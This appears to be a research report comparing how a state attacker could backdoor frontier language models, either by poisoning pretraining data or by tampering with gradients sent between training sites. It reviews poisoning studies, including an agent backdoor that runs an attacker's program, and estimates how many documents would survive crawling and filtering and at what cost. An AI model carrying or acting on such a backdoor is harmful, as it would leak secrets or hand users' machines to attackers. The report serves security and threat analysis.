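# Planting backdoors in AI models: tampering with updates sent between training sites compared with poisoning pretraining data

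## Backdoors, training across several sites, and the two points of attack

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained or written into the model and that appears only under chosen conditions. Otherwise the model works as its developer intended, so ordinary use may never reveal the backdoor. A reviewer can read a conventional program's source code line by line, but a large language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can yet work out from them everything the model will do.

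A state that wanted such a behaviour in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, could use data poisoning, which involves publishing documents on the web and waiting for the developer to collect them as training data. It could also use update tampering, which involves altering the numbers that a developer's sites send one another while jointly training a model. Tampering requires access to a private network or to a site at one end of it, while poisoning can start from an ordinary web page. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the possibility that an adversary poisons a model so that it leaks the company's own research secrets when triggered, and reports that practitioners at frontier companies see this as a growing concern.

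### Backdoor, trigger and attack success rate

Someone could plant a backdoor in a cooking assistant that normally writes recipes in plain prose, so that it writes them in rhyme when the user mentions a lighthouse. The mention of a lighthouse is the trigger, the input or circumstance that activates the backdoor. A trigger can also be a date, a language, a type of task or the presence of a certain tool.

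The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model does what the attacker wanted. If a backdoor is meant to make an assistant rhyme whenever a request mentions a lighthouse, and 180 of 200 such requests get rhyming answers, the attack success rate is 90%. This rate doesn't measure how often the assistant rhymes without the trigger. The attacker also needs to keep that rare, because users will soon complain about unprompted rhyming.

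Making a model worse is easier than planting a backdoor in it. If an attacker damages training so that a cooking assistant forgets ingredients, there is no trigger, any test of its cooking can reveal the fault, and crude interference is enough to cause it. A backdoor has to change one narrow behaviour and leave everything else alone. Large training runs already suffer accidental damage. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong number without reporting an error. Google's engineers expected such events to affect training every week or two at Gemini's scale. These errors can harm a run, but nobody would expect them to teach a model a particular response to a trigger. For the same reason, an experiment in which false updates wreck a model is weak evidence that false updates can plant a backdoor.

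### One document's path through training

A web page about soda bread might be roughly 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). It would be used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when the model learns from a very large corpus drawn mostly from the public web.

A crawler run by the developer or by a supplier copies the page. Poisoned data enters at this step, so the attacker has to act just before it: the page must already be online, or in a dataset that the developer buys, when the copying happens. The research organisation RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so have less exclusive control over it than over other assets.

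The page then has to get through filtering, in which software removes text that looks like spam, gibberish or other low-quality material. Software also removes duplicates, either afterward or at the same time, so if an attacker posts the same page a thousand times, only one copy may remain. Google reports new methods for both steps in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). An attacker who tampers with updates sent between training sites avoids both steps.

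If the soda bread page survives, software cuts it into tokens and mixes it with other text into a batch, which is the material for one training step. Batches are large. The critical batch size is roughly the size beyond which bigger batches bring diminishing returns, and *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study of Meta's training systems, puts it at tens of millions of tokens for recent large language models. In a batch of ten million tokens, the page makes up one part in ten thousand.

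Next comes the gradient. The model tries to predict each token of the batch from the tokens before it, and the hardware works out, for every weight, in which direction and how strongly a small change would improve the predictions. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is the gradient. When several sites share the work, each computes a gradient from its own part of the batch, and the sites then average their results and change the weights. In its plainest form, with K sites and equal shares, the step is

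new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

where g₁ is the gradient from site 1, and so on, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Practical training software also keeps running averages of past gradients, but the order of events is the same.

In update tampering, the attacker alters one site's gradient g after the site computes it and before the sites use the average gradient to update their weights. All sites then apply the same altered update, so their copies of the model still match.

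The main difference between the two attacks is whether the training machines' gradients are correct. Machines that train on a poisoned document compute the correct gradient for bad text, whereas a tampered update contains numbers that no text in the batch produced. The poisoner also has to rely on ordinary training to plant the backdoor and controls only a tiny share of each batch, although experimenters have planted a simple backdoor with as few as 250 documents. An attacker who tampers with updates bypasses that process but has to work out what change to billions of weights would produce the desired behaviour.

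Pretraining repeats these steps many times, and later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. For *Gemini 2.5*, Google used instructions paired with responses, human preference data and examples of tool use, and it describes the instruction data as carefully collected and vetted. A backdoor planted during pretraining by either attack has to survive post-training. Post-training also uses batches and gradients, so both attacks could also be carried out there, but the poisoner would face a smaller and more closely watched dataset, and the tamperer could act only if the developer also spread post-training across several sites.

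### What crosses the link between sites

Developers can divide a training run between distant sites in two main ways. In data parallelism, each site processes different data with the same model, and the sites combine their gradients. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds different layers of the model (the successive blocks of computation that text passes through) and works on what the previous site sends it.

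With data parallelism, gradients cross the link between sites. *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the usual procedure. The chips within each site first add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the total for one slice of the model. Chips that hold the same slice at different sites then exchange and add their totals over the long link. Finally, the chips within each site share the results. An attacker on the long link therefore sees totals for a whole site and cannot pick out the soda bread page's contribution, but doesn't need to, because the total is what changes the weights.

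With pipeline parallelism, the link between sites carries activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. In the other direction it carries the gradients of those activations, which are used to compute weight changes in the earlier layers. An attacker could alter these too, but this would affect the weights only through further computation at the receiving site, so update tampering applies more directly to data parallelism.

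Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) in one building, then moved to more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4. According to Li and colleagues, Meta uses data parallelism across buildings, pipeline parallelism between zones within a building, and the ways of splitting a model that need more communication only inside a single zone. In total, 11.3% of the job's network traffic runs between buildings. Every training step has to wait for this traffic, which includes the gradients that keep the copies of the model in different buildings in sync.

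Parameters (the model's weights) also travel between Meta's buildings, because each GPU saves memory by storing only a slice of the model and fetching the rest when it needs it. An attacker who altered parameters in transit would corrupt a temporary copy, and the damage would reach the stored weights only through the gradients computed from that copy. Li and colleagues also examine a variant that keeps parameter fetching within each building, so that only gradients travel between buildings.

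The paper says cross-building links in Meta's network span tens to hundreds of kilometres, but it places the 100,000-GPU job at the low end of its range for bandwidth and delay. It gives a 99th-percentile delay of 85 microseconds between buildings, compared with 40 within one. Light in optical fibre takes about five microseconds per kilometre, so the buildings in that job could hardly have been more than about 17 kilometres apart. Meta is preparing for longer links because it wants to train on millions of GPUs, and no single location can get enough electricity for that. The paper discusses regions more than 200 kilometres apart.

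Longer links may also change the kind of data sent over them. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Each added expert adds weights, which increases the gradients that data parallelism has to send but not the traffic of pipeline parallelism. In a test on 128 GPUs with 128 experts and a heavily constrained link, Li and colleagues found that training was 49.4% faster with pipeline parallelism outermost. For dense models, which use all their weights on every token, data parallelism usually did better over constrained links. Defenders therefore cannot assume that long-distance traffic will continue to consist of gradients.

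### Which developers train across sites

Google has been the most explicit about training across several sites. *Gemini* reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model in its first Gemini family, in several data centres, with data parallelism between large groups of chips. *Gemini 2.5* again describes synchronous data-parallel training over multiple data centres, where "synchronous" means that all sites finish a step before any of them starts the next.

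OpenAI's statements are less conclusive. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than one cluster could provide and that the company "had to go to multicluster training", according to a transcript in *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the model. Two clusters can be on the same campus, so the training may not have involved distant sites. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) names Abilene in Texas and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers as places where it trains frontier models, but does not claim that any single run spans them.

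Distance is no longer much of an obstacle to training across sites. NVIDIA ran a training job for a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, yet the two sites together reached over 96% of the speed of a single site. This demonstration was far smaller than Meta's job.

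Any developer that trains on the public web is open to poisoning, but tampering between sites is possible only when a developer splits a training run between them. Whether an outsider could alter the traffic also depends on how the developer encrypts the link.

### A capable state attacker, and how to compare the routes

State attackers range from small intelligence services to the most powerful in the world. RAND sorts operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, in which the figures are approximate ceilings.

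| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
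| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money and skill than the table suggests but already have access to sensitive systems.

In this comparison, a capable state attacker is one that can mount an OC5 operation. The state resources in that class include the ability to intercept communication infrastructure, which is directly relevant to attacking the links between training sites. OC5 operations are rare and limited to the handful that the most capable states prioritize most, whereas the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. If one attack fits within an OC4 budget and the other needs OC5, a state can try the cheaper one repeatedly but has to weigh the more expensive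 one against its other priorities.

RAND's report covers weight theft and expressly excludes training-data poisoning and model integrity. Its classes of attacker also apply to backdoors, but its experts' ratings of how feasible each attack is do not. Those experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, so even for weight theft, the ratings are least reliable for the kind of state at issue.

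The comparison uses four measures. Access is what the attacker must reach or control, from a web page that a crawler will visit to a machine that handles unencrypted training traffic. Cost covers money, staff and time. RAND notes that states with existing tools and infrastructure pay far less for one more attack than the full price of developing it, so for a state, cost should mean the extra cost of this operation. Stealth is the chance that nobody notices the operation while it runs or finds the backdoor later, and that anyone who does cannot trace it to the state. Reliability is the chance that the released model, after all its post-training, does what the attacker wanted when the trigger appears. A high attack success rate in a laboratory covers only part of reliability, because the experimenter placed the poisoned data or altered the update directly, while a state would first have to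 gain the access to do so.

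## What a few hundred poisoned documents can and cannot do

Researchers used to measure the poison in a pretraining corpus as a percentage. This implied that the attack gets harder with every generation of models, because corpora keep growing and a fixed percentage of a larger corpus is more text. In October 2025 a group of researchers reported that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. That backdoor only made models write gibberish, and a later attempt to make models take a harmful action needed far more poison to work well. These results do not show that a few hundred web pages would give a state a hidden behaviour it could use.

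### The earlier work on percentages

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with two common kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred.

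Separate models learned to respond to a trigger by writing gibberish, repeating the private text in their prompts, or complying with harmful requests. Others learned a false belief or a preference for one product. These needed no trigger, so they are not backdoors in the sense used here. All of these effects except compliance with harmful requests were still measurable after post-training.

A "measurable" effect means only that the poisoned model differed from a clean one. The gibberish backdoor had a much larger effect. After post-training, some of the poisoned models answered every triggered prompt with gibberish, but without the trigger their answers were as coherent as a clean model's. This backdoor still had an effect when Zhang and colleagues cut the poison to 0.001%, or one million tokens.

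Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage of poisoned data was also the same amount of poisoned text for every model. Their comparison across model sizes therefore could not show whether the percentage or the amount mattered. The difference is large for a frontier developer, because 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus is ten billion tokens, a hundred times the 100 million that Zhang and colleagues used.

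### Seventy-two models and three doses

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and corpus size, with corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions for each combination, and ran each of the 24 resulting set-ups with three different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

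Souly and colleagues used the gibberish backdoor from the earlier work. They measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model gives to the average token of a text, so random text scores high. A rise of 50 already meant the text was visibly degraded.

With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it worked at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, a few novels' worth of text. They made up 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016%, less than a twentieth of that share, for the largest.

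Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the study, plotted the backdoor's strength against the number of poisoned documents a model had seen. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor was almost absent for the first 100 to 125 documents, then appeared abruptly and was close to full strength after 200 to 300. This explains why 100 documents failed. It also suggests that an attacker who publishes 250 documents could fail to plant a backdoor if a developer's filters remove more than half of them.

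The backdoor's strength varied more across model sizes than the number of documents needed to plant it. With 250 documents, the smallest model's perplexity was the last to rise and ended about 240 higher, while the two largest models ended 400 to 500 higher. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart. These figures are averages over prompts, so the main experiment doesn't give an attack success rate.

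### Why the number of documents might matter more than the percentage

A poisoned document's share of a training step's gradient depends on the batch size, not on the number of batches in the run. If the developer doubles the corpus, the model takes more clean steps, but the step containing the poisoned document is as strong as before. The extra clean steps could still undo what the model learned from the poisoned document. This is unlikely if the trigger never appears in ordinary text, because clean steps then don't train the model to respond to it normally.

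Souly and colleagues mention another possible reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples, and this could offset the dilution by their larger corpora. If that were the whole explanation, adding clean data without enlarging the model should weaken the attack. In the runs on half and double the usual data, at 600 million and 2 billion parameters, the amount of clean data varied fourfold, but the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. So dilution alone seems to have little effect, at least over that range.

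The researchers also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. Retraining a large model for every variation would have cost too much, so they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published copy saved halfway through its original training. Over 300 steps, they varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, regardless of their share, and came close to 100%.

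When poison made up a larger share of a batch (the tests used 10%, 25% and 50%), the model needed to see more poisoned samples before the backdoor worked. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to learn from poison in several separate steps, so packing many poisoned samples into one step partly wastes them. In a related test with batches made entirely of poison, the attack success rate was high after four batches, or about 4,100 samples at 1,024 per batch. The researchers expect real attackers' documents to be scattered thinly, so this inefficiency would seldom protect a developer.

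The same pattern held in fine-tuning. There the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. They fitted this formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

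where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. A hundredfold larger dataset would cost the attacker four more examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so it's better to take from this the weak dependence on n than the exact numbers.

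Researchers repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The size of the training step mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Lowering the learning rate (η in the formula for a training step) to a sixteenth of its earlier value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

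### From 13 billion parameters to a frontier run

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow. The training corpus includes more untrusted text, which gives an attacker more places to put documents, while the number of documents needed stays about the same. This is an extrapolation for frontier models, because nobody in these studies poisoned the pretraining of a model above 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern continues.

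One reason for doubt is that backdoors fade. After poisoning Pythia, Souly and colleagues trained it on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though they tested only three mixtures, too few to infer a rule. The decline was starker in fine-tuning. When all the poison came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the attack success rate close to zero.

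During pretraining, a backdoor can fade between one poisoned document and the next. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on 260 billion tokens containing 250 poisoned documents, or about one every billion tokens. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would be 40 billion tokens apart, which is several times longer than the stretches of clean training in the Pythia tests. If fading between documents matters, a constant number of them can't remain enough as corpora keep growing.

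Larger batches also make the attack harder because they dilute each poisoned document. A poisoned document of 1,680 tokens was about one part in 1,250 of a Pythia batch, and it would be one part in 6,000 of a batch of ten million tokens. But larger models learn more from each example. It is hard to predict which effect is stronger, and experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters can't settle the question.

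### What post-training removes

The 250-document result applies to models that have only been pretrained. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training, but a small test in their appendix suggests that it could weaken them. The test used the language-switching backdoor, in which German answers stood in for malicious ones. The researchers imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero on the poisoned Pythia. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had backdoored during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%.

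Two studies from 2026 found similar drops, though in both the researchers planted the backdoor after pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests. When the researchers then applied DPO, or reinforcement learning based on human preferences, with clean data, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero.

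The backdoor could come back, though, when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned a small part of the preference data. The combined attack was stronger than either one alone. They think clean preference training switches the backdoor off without erasing it. An attacker who can only publish web pages would seldom be able to poison the preference data too.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents, which edit and run software for a user. They assumed that a developer builds its agent on someone else's model, which already has a backdoor that makes the agent send out credentials. Before the developer's training, the attack always succeeded. After supervised fine-tuning on clean tasks, it succeeded 8% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% with a 30-billion-parameter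 model. Reinforcement learning on more clean tasks left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

These results look inconsistent with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The difference may come partly from what the post-training teaches. Safety training directly trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which counteracts a backdoor that makes it comply, whereas ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model how to respond to a strange trigger for gibberish. This explanation fits the language-switching test and the failure of Zhang and colleagues' compliance backdoor. It fits Zhan and colleagues' coding agents less well, because their clean fine-tuning never included the trigger and still removed most of the backdoor.

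Model size may also matter. Souly and colleagues point to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoors into those models directly. To learn what a web poisoner could achieve, researchers had to poison a model's pretraining data and then put the same model through a full round of clean post-training.

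### A harmful action, planted in pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues ran that experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using 100 billion tokens of web text in most runs. They then turned the models into agents that carry out requests by writing commands for the command line. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls, which would in effect hand over the user's machine.

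The post-training used only clean data. It began with supervised fine-tuning on roughly 140,000 examples, followed by DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers and then reinforcement learning on 200 tasks that software could check. Apart from a smaller safety set, half of the supervised examples were about command-line work. Commercial developers use the same stages on a larger scale.

Hu and colleagues tested two types of trigger. An ordinary trigger is a kind of text that turns up naturally in requests at the organisation the attacker is targeting, so the attacker doesn't need to be present when it fires. A rare trigger is an unusual string, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. For each of about 1,000 triggered requests they let the agent try 32 times. They report both how many requests led to the malicious command at least once and how often a single attempt did.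 These are the averages over three seeds after all post-training, with poison at 0.1% of the corpus:

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts | Rare trigger, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command about half the time on a single attempt. Post-training did almost nothing to stop this. Over 32 attempts, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor also worked on examples of the ordinary trigger that were not in the poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they matched clean models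 in general ability.

The results varied a lot between seeds. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An attacker gets one training run and cannot choose the seed.

The content of the documents mattered as well as their quantity. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of poisoned document, and the figures above come from the more effective kind. With the other kind, at the same 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% over 32 attempts with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one.

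Hu and colleagues prefer to judge the attack by 32 attempts rather than one, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That's reasonable if the attacker wants any way into an organisation, but less so if the agent has to act at a particular moment.

With the rare trigger, repeating the same request 32 times also raised the success rate only from 1.8% to 10.5%. The rate would have reached about 44% if every attempt had the same 1.8% chance, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of requests.

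### How the doses compare

The headline agent result came from a corpus of 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poison. That is about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with poison at 0.0005% of the corpus, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. The agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single attempts.

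That 1.4% is about 14 requests out of 1,000, from one seed. The effect appears to be real, because the agent never issued the command on the same requests without the rare trigger. But twenty times as much poison gave a lower rate, 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, and differences between such small rates mean little.

The two studies also used documents of different lengths. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so they needed 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the earlier study, to reach 500,000 tokens. When they used 250 documents, about 50,000 tokens, they got 0.0% in all five runs, including one with the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary trigger.

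| Study | Behaviour and trigger | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, before post-training | 250 | 420,000 | Worked at every size up to 13 billion parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, after post-training | Not comparable | 1 million | Still measurable |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Malicious command, ordinary trigger | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0% over 32 attempts |
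| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Malicious command, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% over 32 attempts, 0.07% on one |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Malicious command, rare trigger | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% over 32 attempts, 0.04% on one |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Malicious command, rare trigger | About 500,000 | 100 million | 10.5% over 32 attempts, 1.8% on one |
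| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Malicious command, ordinary trigger | About 500,000 | 100 million | 92.7% over 32 attempts, 50.9% on one |

A few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish. Zhang and colleagues' result at one million tokens suggests that a backdoor planted with somewhat more poisoned data can survive ordinary post-training. A few hundred documents have not yet produced a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

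This does not prove that small doses cannot work. Hu and colleagues did not run the experiment most relevant to a state, which would test the ordinary trigger on the 4-billion-parameter model at doses between 250 documents and the full 0.1%. Even the very low success rate at a dose of 0.0005% might be useful to an attacker whose trigger reaches an agent thousands of times. If each encounter had a 0.07% chance of success, a thousand encounters would give about an even chance of at least one success.

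Model size could also affect the success rate. At 0.1% poison, success rose steeply between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But their runs with less poison do not follow that trend. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single seed, and the larger models trained on larger corpora. Even so, if success depended only on the number of documents, and larger models were more vulnerable, the largest model should have had the highest rate.

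So nobody knows whether an action backdoor in a frontier model would need a fixed amount of poison or a fixed share of the corpus. With a corpus of ten trillion tokens, matching Hu and colleagues' strongest result would take about 500,000 short documents if the amount is fixed, or about 50 million if the share is fixed.

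## Getting poisoned documents into a training corpus: access and cost

An attacker can poison pretraining data without breaking into any system, because anyone can publish a web page, and a crawler may copy it into a training corpus before any employee of the AI company sees it.

The drawback is that the attacker can't control which documents reach the model. Crawler operators, data suppliers and the developer all discard some material, and the attacker doesn't see their rules or what they keep. The cost of this route depends mostly on how many documents the attacker has to publish for enough of them to get through.

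### What the attacker does not control

A page can't affect a model if no crawler collects it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed junk text to AI crawlers. The operators of these tools face the same obstacles as a poisoner, although the tools plant no backdoor. The researchers searched for eight public web addresses that supporters said were serving such text in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training corpora. Crawls from January to June 2026 had stored 564 distinct junk documents from three of the addresses and none from the other five. One of those five sites blocked AI crawlers, and another answered the archive's crawler only with notices that it was making too many requests.

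Removing duplicates also reduces the number of poisoned documents. One of the three tools served the same few pages under many addresses, so the 179 copies in Common Crawl came to only 55 different documents. A document that passes the duplicate check may still have little effect, because some developers weight pages by quality score during training. Others have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which can delete the words the attacker was relying on.

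The attacker doesn't control the timing either. FineWeb, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, covers crawls up to June 2025, so it doesn't include a page that went online that July. The attacker also can't choose when during training the page is used, and a backdoor learned early may fade during later training on clean data.

Placing poisoned text in advertisements on other people's websites doesn't get it into Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examined more than a million advertising slots on pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements in them. Nearly all the slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

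### Lapsed web addresses and encyclopedia snapshots

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether a real attacker could do so. They studied ten datasets of images with captions or names attached. For legal and storage reasons, publishers release these datasets as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If the registration of a listed domain has lapsed, a stranger can buy the domain and serve different images to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

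The share of images at lapsed addresses ranged from 0.29% in a dataset from 2022 to 6.48% in one from 2010. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because some addresses had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers took to collect it.

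Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domain names from each dataset and recorded who requested the images, without serving any. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

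Their other target was Wikipedia. Developers usually train on its periodic snapshots rather than on the live site. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could have got malicious edits into the snapshot versions of 6.5% of English articles. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2%. They based these estimates on records of past edits and did not change anything on Wikipedia. They say that bans and limits on editing speed would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

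Both results are less useful for estimating the cost of an attack on a frontier text model. A developer that runs its own crawler doesn't depend on someone else's old list of web addresses. Wikipedia has also become a much smaller part of training data. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but Graf and colleagues estimate that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus.

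After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets gained cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes its hash. A user can compute the hash of each downloaded image and discard the image if the result doesn't match the hash in the dataset. The researchers also added this as an optional check to the most popular downloading tool.

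The hash check discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. For this reason, LAION-400M's maintainers made its hashes optional. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks.

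The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. Carlini and colleagues had suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot while editors catch bad edits. They estimated that editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. They don't report that Wikimedia made either change.

### How many documents to publish

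Let s be the fraction of published documents that end up in the training corpus. For 250 documents to survive, which is the smallest number that planted the gibberish backdoor, the attacker has to publish

N = 250 / s

The table shows N for four assumed values of s. The last column shows N for 500,000 short documents, the number used to get the strongest result for a harmful agent action.

| Assumed s | Published for 250 to survive | Published for 500,000 to survive |
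|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 million |
| 4% | 6,250 | 12.5 million |
| 0.13% | About 192,000 | About 385 million |
| 0.01% | 2.5 million | 5 billion |

If writing and placing a document costs one dollar, the numbers in the table are also costs in dollars. Getting 250 documents through fits within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation, even in the worst row. Getting 500,000 through exceeds that budget at a survival rate of 4% or lower. The one-dollar figure is only a guess, and software that writes and posts text automatically could make it much lower.

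The values of 4% and 0.13% come from Graf and colleagues, who studied comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. They then replaced real comments with their own text in stored copies of these pages, so nothing went onto the live web, and processed the copies with the public tools behind Dolma 3. The inserted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters:

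0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The 0.13% chance applies to a page picked at random. An attacker who tries only pages with comment sections can drop the first factor, which raises the chance to about 4%. That figure is somewhat too high, since fewer than a quarter of those pages allow comments without an account.

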